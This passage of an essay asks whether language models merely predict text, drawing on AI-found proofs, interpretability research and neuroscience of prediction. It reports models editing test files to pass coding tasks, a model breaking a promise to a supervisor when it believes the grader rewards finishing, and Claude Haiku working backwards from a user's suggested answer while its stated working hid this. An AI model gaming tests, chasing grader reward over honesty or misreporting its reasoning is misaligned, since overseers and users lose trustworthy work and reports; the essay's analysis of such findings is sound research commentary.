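The proofs' novelty does not by itself count against Shanahan's view, because he accepts that models do more than paste fragments together. The proofs also draw on familiar mathematics. Aaronson's early impression is that both involve a difficult kind of compression and finish with diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. A defender of the continuation question could say that each proof is a likely continuation of the mathematical literature, in a generous sense of "likely".

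A text can be a plausible continuation of a problem without being a proof. A seventy-page paper with one false step may read just as well as a correct one, but Lean will reject it. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's earlier release, in October, of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Its system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. If the mathematicians had asked how a text that begins with an open problem might continue, a failed attempt would often have been a good answer, since the literature contains many failed attempts. They counted such attempts as failures because they had asked for solutions.

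A system with a checker can also return text that its model was very unlikely to write. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 independent attempts, and the software runs 10,000 attempts and discards everything Lean rejects. The system then has about a 63% chance of returning a correct proof. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe how either company found its proof.

People can also do the checking. On the same day as the two proofs, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster algorithm for connecting all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Aaronson reports that they credit AI, specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, with its main ideas, which they write "were entirely generated by AI". They then verified and simplified the argument. We would naturally say that they had asked Astra for an algorithm.

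These results show that an AI system can give a correct answer that no collection of text contained, but they don't show how much training on checked answers contributed, as opposed to better base models or longer reasoning.

### Whose request does the reply follow?

A checking program tests only what its makers wrote it to test. Lean certifies the formal statement in its files, so a mathematician has to make sure this statement expresses the question they had in mind. Tests for ordinary software are much looser. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding problems and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to pass by editing the test files instead of writing the code that the problems required.

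A model might do this from a narrow habit, such as always skipping a difficult test, or its behaviour might depend more generally on what it has learned about the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The formula for p_new is consistent with both, because it describes how rewards change probabilities during training, and a model can be shaped by rewards without representing the grader that gave them.

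Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for the general dependence. They took four stages from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then gave copies of each stage further next-token training on invented memos, articles and style guides, about 4,600 for each of two parties. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The measure was

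grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when users favour them

If 70% of the first copy's solutions used comprehensions and 40% of the second's did, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers needed the opposing preference because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that other parties shared it.

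The swap also addresses a possible defence of the continuation question, that the documents simply made certain words more common. Both copies were trained on documents in which one party favours comprehensions and the other favours loops. The swap changes which party prefers which, so a model that merely repeated whatever its latest documents praised would show little or no gap.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages of training. This happened whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less.

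Højmark and colleagues also tried a conflict with more at stake. In these documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the other way round. In the test itself, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs for the task. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
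|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of these documents, so it hadn't learned to do so from them. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

Within each row the task and the promise are the same, yet the reply depends heavily on what the model has learned about scoring. This suggests a third candidate for what the model is being asked, besides the Moon question and the original continuation question, namely which reply would score best. This candidate resembles Shanahan's amended question, with an automatic grader in place of human raters, and it supports his warning that a reply may track something other than what the user wanted to know. But it doesn't support his conclusion about what the user asked. If an exam asks for the capital of Mali, a pupil who writes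 whatever the examiner likes to see has still been asked that question. When the grader rewards only correct answers, a pupil or a model aiming for the best score will also try to answer correctly.

The study's headline numbers have less bearing on users' questions than they appear to. The "users" in the documents were programmers in general, and their preferences were about coding style, which has no right answer. The test about promises set the grader against OpenAI's leadership rather than users. Højmark and colleagues do show a transcript in which a late model disregards a request for an odd number because a stray block of text said that a grader rewarded even ones, but they say they chose it as an illustration.

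The rise was also uneven, clear on short Python problems and the promise task but mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks. The result comes from a single training run, and the safety training that a released model receives might change it. The extra training on invented documents could also have altered the copies in unintended ways.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. A gap's growth across stages is therefore more trustworthy than its size at any one stage, because any bias in the documents was the same throughout. The method also detected the effect of Redwood's training. On the choice between comprehensions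 and loops, the average gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat on tests. For Redwood's other model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

A test closer to the Moon question would train one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward a popular falsehood and users want the truth, and a second copy on documents in which those preferences are reversed. Researchers could then ask both copies what happens when you break a mirror. If only the first copy mentioned bad luck, the model would be following the grader. If both copies gave the true answer, that would be evidence that their replies to this question didn't depend on what they had learned about the grader.

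## What happens inside a model when it answers a factual question?

Researchers can test what a reply depends on by changing what a model has read, as in the experiments on graders. They can also look at the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the reply. They can't tell from the training goal what they will find there, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. A model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by reproducing a sentence it has memorised, or by working out that Dallas is in Texas and recalling the capital of Texas. If both methods gave "Austin" the same probability, they would have the same loss.

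### How researchers trace a reply

A transformer's layers contain two kinds of machinery. Attention moves information from one place in the text to another, and simple units called neurons process the information at each place. One neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers developed a method called circuit tracing to get around this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method has four steps:

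1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls it a replacement model. For Haiku it has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often responds to something a person can recognise, such as a word, a topic or a step in a calculation.
2. They label each feature by reading passages that make it active. If the passages are mostly about Texas, they label it "Texas".
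3. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They draw the result as a network called an attribution graph, remove the weak links, and group features with similar labels.
4. They return to the original model, turn a group of features down or up, and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most because the replacement model only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of these changes, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

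### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt about Dallas with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the probability of "Austin". When the researchers turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they turned down the features for naming a capital, the model's completions weren't capitals.

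They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features represented California. Next, they reran the original prompt with the Texas features turned down and the California features turned up. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain this, because the answer depended on which state the model placed Dallas in, and the prompt doesn't name the state.

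The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. For this prompt, then, the model partly works out the answer in two steps and partly recalls it through a shortcut.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested more questions of this kind on newer models. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

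On 50 such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new intermediate step 54% of the time after a swap, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, as it should if the model identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs. If the pattern for "spider" contained a little of the pattern for "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

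The same team also swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. So these prompts seem to draw on one representation of France. The swap was less reliable for other subjects. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

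The Moon question needs no intermediate step like Texas. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that several routes usually contribute when a model recalls a fact. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. If the model answers the Moon question the same way, it doesn't look up "Neil Armstrong" in a single place, as it would in a table.

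### Familiar names

Michael Batkin is not a known athlete. When Lindsey and colleagues left out the usual chat format and gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it replied with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him.

They traced the apology to a group of features they labelled "can't answer". The chat format activates these features, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

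To test this account, the researchers switched on the known-answer features while the model was reading the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But switching on the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

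It can also go wrong without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, the model declined to answer.

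Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument explains why a model that fits its training text will invent facts. The Karpathy case suggests how an assistant trained to decline can still invent an answer, because the model may be familiar with a person from its training text even if that text never included a particular fact, such as their birthday.

### Rhymes, line breaks and journal volumes

A model that outputs one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

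Researchers also switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the plan. When the model does plan, the word it plans to end the line with helps make an earlier word such as "like" more probable.

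Researchers have also studied a task that is purely about continuing text. Many documents have lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, how wide the other lines are and whether the next word will fit. If lines hold 45 characters and the current one has 40, a nine-letter word must go on the next line. But the model receives tokens, which don't come with a count of their letters.

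In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku predicts where a line of text will break. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line and represents the running total as a position along a curve in its internal activity. Different features cover different stretches of the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention then compares this position with the line width to estimate how much room is left, and the model uses that estimate to predict the next token.

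Predicting text can also involve arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum, separately works out that it ends in 5, and combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did this, it instead describes the method taught in school, with a carried 1. One of the features it uses is active when it adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

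The answer is 1995 whether someone asks for the likely next token in that reference or when the volume came out. In this case, the model finds the likely token by working out the date.

### Continuing a passage or answering a question about it

What happens inside a model before it outputs its probabilities can depend on whether it is continuing a passage or answering a question about it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with fixed line widths and asked it to continue each passage, to say how many characters its lines held, or to give the first letter of that number. They then swapped the internal patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties. One passage gave these results:

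| Task | Are patterns for numbers present? | Reply before the swap | Reply after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | no | breaks the line in about the right place | same place |
| Give the line width | yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | yes | F | S |

The model needs to keep track of the width in all three tasks. Its answer depends on the patterns associated with number words when it has to state the width or work something out from it, but it continues the passage without using those patterns.

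They found a similar split with passages in Spanish. They swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage. The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still continued in fluent Spanish.

Post-training also affects what a model represents while it reads. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the base model's strongest patterns included "pain", "now" and "feels", which fit the task of predicting the rest of the sentence. The post-trained model's included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". Both models gave similar replies, but the post-trained one seems to have begun assessing the situation before reaching the end of the user's description.

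These differences don't exactly match the difference between continuing text and answering questions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also classify simple recall of a fact as largely automatic. When they suppressed the strongest of these patterns in each passage, accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, though scores on open trivia questions fell sharply. The Moon question may therefore be more like continuing a familiar passage than like reporting a line width.

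### Looking for truth inside a text predictor

None of this settles Shanahan's claim that a text predictor's mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to truth. To test it, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, record a model's internal activity as it reads each one, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones using the recordings. A linear probe multiplies each number in a recording by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the statement true if the total is high or false if it is low. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers often call a "truth direction".

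*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) traces this work back to Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then used labelled statements and found that a probe trained on one subject could work on others. When they pushed the model's activity along the direction, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This result is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because a probe may pick up information the model never uses.

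A probe might also pick up something that usually accompanies truth. Words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France", tend to make true sentences. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on the same statements with "not" added. Negation is a good test because it separates truth from word association:

| Statement | Do the names go together? | Is it true? |
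|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes |

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) repeated this test at every layer of a model. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on other plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, they labeled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. We would expect this from a probe that follows the second column of the table. In the middle layers, probes trained only on plain statements also worked well on negated ones. The early layers seem to represent which names go together, while the middle layers seem to represent something much closer to whether the whole sentence is true.

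The signal is more complex than a single "truth direction". According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that a model needs at least two directions, one of which marks whether a statement is affirmative or negative. In the paper's own tests on small models, a single direction captured less of the signal when the model knew fewer of the facts. *Correctness Is a Direction* describes a 2025 result that probes transfer between similar tasks but fail on very different ones. A model may therefore have several signals for correctness, each useful for some kinds of question.

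### Why predicting text might require a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why training on text could produce such a signal. True statements tend to appear alongside true ones and false statements alongside false ones, so a model that detects a false statement can better predict the rest of the document.

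Suppose that half of all documents are reliable, with 99% of their statements true, and half are careless, with only 50% true. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones should always assign a probability of about 0.75 to the next statement being true. A model that can tell them apart should assign 0.83 after one true statement and 0.51 after one false statement. This would lower its average loss in predicting whether the next statement is true from 0.57 to 0.52.

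Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer on artificial data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps of training. Much later, its internal activity began to separate true statements from false ones, and its loss fell further. They also found signs of the same pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

This explanation bears on whether a model follows the most common wording or the better evidence. Suppose most documents say that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but the documents that are right about chemistry and geography deny it. A model that has learned which statements tend to appear alongside other true ones could mark the superstition as false, even though it is written more often. If otherwise reliable documents repeated the superstition too, this method would mark it as true. The signal would then reflect what careful writers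 agree on, which is usually but not always true.

Activity in a model's middle layers differs between true and false sentences, even when word association favors the false ones. Shanahan's claim is therefore too strong if it means that nothing inside a text predictor responds to whether a sentence is true, but he is right that a bare model can't check a sentence against the world.

A truth signal also doesn't guarantee a true reply. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would output "True" or "False" when told to be truthful, told to deceive, or told neither. When a model is deceiving as instructed, a probe that predicts its output well is a bad guide to the facts. So anyone who finds a direction that predicts replies has to check whether it tracks the facts or only the model's output.

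### How much tracing explains

Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even in these cases they recovered only a small part of what the model did. The Dallas, Batkin and rabbit examples are evidence that such mechanisms exist, but not that most replies work this way.

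The original method also took the model's attention as given, so a graph could trace what happened to information but not explain why the model retrieved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added part of that explanation. Other research groups, including Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire, have worked with Anthropic on replications and extensions, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

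Another weakness is that researchers supply the labels. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes features that were vaguer than their names, such as one labelled "God" that could respond to any awe-inspiring text. It also reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model. The swap provides further support for the Texas result, because it changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A label that nobody has tested in this way is much weaker evidence of what a model represents.

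Individual neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers once thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considers this work important but thinks some of the excitement about it went too far. Knowing what most neurons do wouldn't by itself explain how they combine to produce a particular reply.

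A complete account of what happens inside a model is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither announcement undermines the findings about Dallas or line breaks, but researchers are unlikely to produce a full trace of an ordinary answer from a current assistant soon.

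### When the model answers a different question

Even a full trace wouldn't show what the user had asked. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. The trace showed that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku got 8 whatever the user suggested.

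The two replies could look equally careful. Tracing shows that the square root depended on the number in the problem and the cosine on the user's suggestion. Tracing is good evidence about which question an output answers, and sometimes the only evidence, as when Haiku's written working concealed what it had done.

But we can call the 0.8 a mistake only because we know that the user wanted the cosine. If the user had asked which cosine would lead to an answer of 4, the same calculation would have been correct. The trace would look much the same in both cases, so the user's words and purpose must determine which question was asked.

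## Are people next-word predictors too?

According to a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by predicting what it will see, hear and feel next. Yet when we ask a friend who first walked on the Moon, we don't usually think of the reply as a prediction. If a language model's training in prediction shows that we are really asking it for likely words, then perhaps we are really asking our friends for something similar.

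In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people are predictors too on every level where an AI is one, and that on some levels neither is. Kelsey Piper had argued that post-training makes chatbots more than next-token predictors, and some readers had replied that it only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts tokens. Alexander thinks these readers confuse the levels.

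### Alexander's four levels

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | companies, which seek profit |
| How it learns | predicting the next piece of sensory input | predicting the next token |
| What it learns to do | ordinary thinking, such as carrying the one in a sum | probably something similar, using a model of the world |
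| What carries this out | activity in brain cells | activity in an artificial network |

The genome can't hold everything a person needs to know, such as the words of their native language or their mother's face, so evolution gave people ways to learn from experience. AI companies gave their models learning algorithms for much the same reason. Alexander calls the brain's method a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction. A child learns to add partly because, when a teacher says "three plus three is", adding is the only reliable way to predict the next word. Once the child can add, they do it without wondering what the teacher would say.

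Language models and brains both look strange at the lowest level. Alexander mentions the curves that Claude uses to predict line breaks, and says researchers have described similarly odd shapes in the activity of brain cells that track location. People aren't aware of these shapes when they navigate.

Alexander's main argument is an analogy with evolution. Evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. A monk can even take a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolved to promote reproduction. Alexander concludes that we can't tell what a system is doing from what its designer or its training rewarded.

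This is a good argument against the doubtful step in Shanahan's reasoning, which is that whatever we ask a system, we are really asking the question its underlying operation answers. If that were true, then when Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, she would really be asking what he will sense next, or which of his brain cells will fire. The objection works even if the brain doesn't learn by prediction, because the brain must have some underlying operation, and that operation is unlikely to be about which country is south of Rwanda.

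The argument has a gap, though, if it is meant to show that people and models are alike. Alexander treats prediction as a way of learning, whereas Shanahan describes what a trained model does every time it runs, which is to build its replies from next-token predictions. For people to be like models in this respect, they would also have to produce their replies by predicting words. Alexander doesn't argue that they do, and says that people solving a maths problem are just doing maths.

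### Learning, listening and answering

Readers could take Alexander's argument to support any of three claims:

1. People learn by predicting what they will sense next.
2. People predict upcoming words while they listen or read.
3. People answer questions by predicting the words of the answer.

Only the claim about answering implies that Bob's reply to Alice is the same kind of thing as a language model's reply, and that claim doesn't follow from either of the others.

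How someone learned a fact doesn't determine how they use it. A student might learn the capitals of Africa from flash cards, guessing each one before turning the card over. Years later, the student needn't guess when someone asks for the capital of Mali, and may instead remember Bamako, work it out from a half-remembered map, or look it up.

Predicting what someone else will say also differs from deciding what to say. Suppose Bob knows that Alice always mixes up the first two people on the Moon. When she begins "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he expects to hear "Buzz". If she instead asks him who was first, he answers "Neil Armstrong". Similarly, a tennis player has to predict where an opponent's serve will land, but that doesn't make the player's own serve a prediction.

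Some people defend something close to the claim about answering. MPCR Lab's *LLMs and the Brain* describes a keynote in which Elan Barenholtz proposed that how transformers work, including their token-by-token output, may provide a unified account of human thought and behaviour. On the other side, a reader commenting on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that people also generate what they say and evaluate it before saying it. Studies of speaking are the best evidence on that question, while studies of listening and reading are mainly relevant to the second claim.

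### Predictive coding and surprisal

The theory behind Alexander's second level is predictive coding. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes it as the theory that the brain makes predictions, compares them with what happens, and uses the errors to improve later predictions. Neuroscientists first developed it to explain vision and later extended it to language. Suppose a listener hears "our story begins deep in the" and expects "ocean", but the next word is "rainforest". The mismatch produces an error signal, which the listener's brain uses to revise its expectations for this story, and perhaps also for similar words in future.

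Alexander writes as though neuroscientists had established that people are predictors of sensory input. Antonello is more cautious, and says that how the brain learns is perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience. Most studies of listening can't answer that question because they record adults who already know their language. They test whether people predict, not whether people learned their language by predicting.

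Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is also the penalty used in training a language model. *A systematic evaluation of Dutch large language models' surprisal estimates* (Boeve and Bogaerts, 2025) describes the most influential account of surprisal's role in reading, surprisal theory. Under this theory, a word's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its probability, so halving the probability should add the same amount of difficulty whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

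Many experiments have found that people read words with higher surprisal more slowly. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, electrodes on the scalp also pick up an electrical brain response called the N400, which is usually larger for words that don't fit the context. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that researchers disagree about what causes these effects. One possibility is that the earlier words have already activated the expected word or its meaning, so less work remains when it arrives. Another is that the brain activates nothing in advance and finds an odd word harder to combine with the rest of the sentence.

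Both explanations fit a response that comes after the word. We recognise a friend at the door faster than a stranger, even when we weren't expecting anyone.

Much of what surprisal measures also has little to do with sentence structure. In *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, Slaats and Martin (2025) trained one small network on film and television subtitles and another on the same subtitles with the words in each sentence shuffled. They then measured the surprisal of each word in new sentences. The network trained on intact sentences predicted the words better, with an average surprisal of 6.42 bits against 7.00. But the two networks' values had a correlation of 0.91, apparently because both depend heavily on how common each word is. A match between surprisal and reading times is therefore weak evidence that readers use the whole context to predict the next word.

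Slaats and Martin add that people easily understand sentences they would never have expected, which is how they learn anything new from a conversation. They accept that probability helps people work out the structure of a sentence, but they object to treating surprisal, which only measures how unexpected a word was, as an explanation of understanding.

### Looking for the word before it arrives

Two studies seemed to provide more direct evidence. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared 43 artificial neural networks with recordings of people's brains as they read or listened. Scientific American's *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-* reports that the networks best at predicting the next word were also best at predicting brain activity and reading times. The researchers found no such link for the other language tasks they tested. Fedorenko suggested that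 brains and these networks may share an objective, something like "optimizing for predictive representation".

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for next-word prediction in brain activity. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, listened to a half-hour podcast without being told to predict. The researchers represented each word by a list of numbers that reflects which other words it tends to occur with. They then fitted a formula to estimate brain activity at a chosen moment before or after a word began from that word's numbers, and tested it on words they had left out of the fitting.

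The formula beat chance up to 800 milliseconds before a word began. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, the brain activity beforehand fitted GPT-2's prediction better than the word the speaker said. If GPT-2 had predicted "ocean" and the speaker said "rainforest", the activity before the word would look more like activity for "ocean". Goldstein and colleagues took these results as direct evidence that the brain, like a language model, continuously predicts the next word.

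Later work has weakened both arguments. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, repeated the kind of comparison Schrimpf's team had made, using scans of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts. They took 97 representations of the same words from language models, translation programs and other software. Like Schrimpf's team, they found that representations that were better for predicting the next word were also better for predicting brain activity. But other measures worked about as well:

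| What the representation is good for | Correlation with predicting brain activity |
|---|---|
| predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| reconstructing the other representations | 0.86 |
| reconstructing one from an English-to-German translation program | 0.78 |

The top row does not show that the brain's aim is to predict words. By the same reasoning, the bottom row would show that its aim is to translate English into German, and none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth think a representation does well on all these measures because it contains many kinds of information about language, and training on next-word prediction happens to be a good way of finding that information.

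Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2. Its last layer is the best for predicting the next word, but in the small version, which has 12 layers, the ninth was the best for predicting brain activity. Adding the last layer to the ninth did not explain any more of the activity anywhere in the cortex. This is evidence against the idea that the brain represents upcoming words much as GPT-2's last layer does. The brain might still predict something more abstract than words, or predict too quickly to be detected by a scanner that takes one image every two seconds. They accept that possibility, but want supporters of the theory to say what evidence would count against it.

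### A sound recording that seems to predict

The evidence from before a word begins has a different problem, which is that the same signs can appear without prediction. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, first found the signs in magnetic recordings of brain activity from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The formula beat chance before a word began, and did better when the word was easy to predict. They then ran the same analysis on the sound of the audiobook, which can't predict anything, and found both signs again.

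The name "Sherlock Holmes" shows how this can happen. The word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", so researchers who know that the next word is "Holmes" can use their formula to estimate the sound of "Sherlock", or a brain's response to hearing it. The formula works backwards from the later word to the earlier one, so the estimate can be right even if the listener's brain did not look ahead. Neighbouring words in ordinary text are also related in many less obvious ways, through their topic, their grammar and how often people use them together.

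Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They had tried removing word pairs that occurred more than once, and removing the information that each word's numbers shared with the previous word's. When Schönmann and colleagues made similar corrections, the sound recording still appeared to predict, both in their own data and in the podcast from the 2022 study. The finding about GPT-2's wrong guesses may have the same explanation, since GPT-2 predicted "ocean" because it fits the words the listener had just heard.

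A second set of recordings, from 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech, strengthens the case. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the listeners' brain activity. If the advantage came from the listeners' own predictions, it should have appeared with this voice too. The researchers note that it may also have been missing because they had far less data for each person.

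Schönmann and colleagues leave open the possibility that people predict words, and point to the many studies in which readers and listeners respond to small differences in how predictable a word is. Their result removes what had looked like the most direct evidence of prediction. The remaining evidence comes from responses after the word, and is harder to interpret. Antonello, commenting on their paper, recommends experiments that intervene in the process instead of only looking for correlations.

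### Words and phrases

In a 2026 study in Nature Neuroscience, Zou, Poeppel, Ding and colleagues accept that people predict words but suggest they do so selectively. Speakers group words into phrases, which linguists call constituents. In "She had an idea", the words "an idea" form a constituent, but "had an" doesn't. Using brain recordings and tests in which people filled in a word, the researchers found that predictions are more accurate within a constituent than across its boundary. They think the brain saves working memory by making less accurate predictions than it could.

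ESI (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt where some of the team work, concludes that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. That goes further than the finding, because people who predict better within phrases are still predicting words. Many phrase boundaries are also hard for any predictor. Only a few words are plausible after "the first person to walk on the", but many are plausible once "Moon" is added. People would differ from models if their accuracy dropped more at the boundary than the text itself explains.

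Sensitivity to phrases doesn't separate people from models either. Nai Ding, one of the researchers, had already worked on an experiment that found it in both. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, told people and ChatGPT about a man called John, who would turn "She had an idea" into "she had". They then asked what John would say for a new sentence, such as "We put some orders together". Replying "We put together" removes a constituent, "some orders", while replying "We put some" removes "orders together", which isn't one. The single example is consistent with both answers, and the instructions never mention phrases.

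Both people and ChatGPT removed whole constituents much more often than chance. On a set of sentences with the same structure in English and Chinese, the rates were:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 87% | 43% |

Four other models gave broadly similar results in a more general version of the test. A small network trained only on this task needed about 50 examples to reach the rate that people and ChatGPT reached with one.

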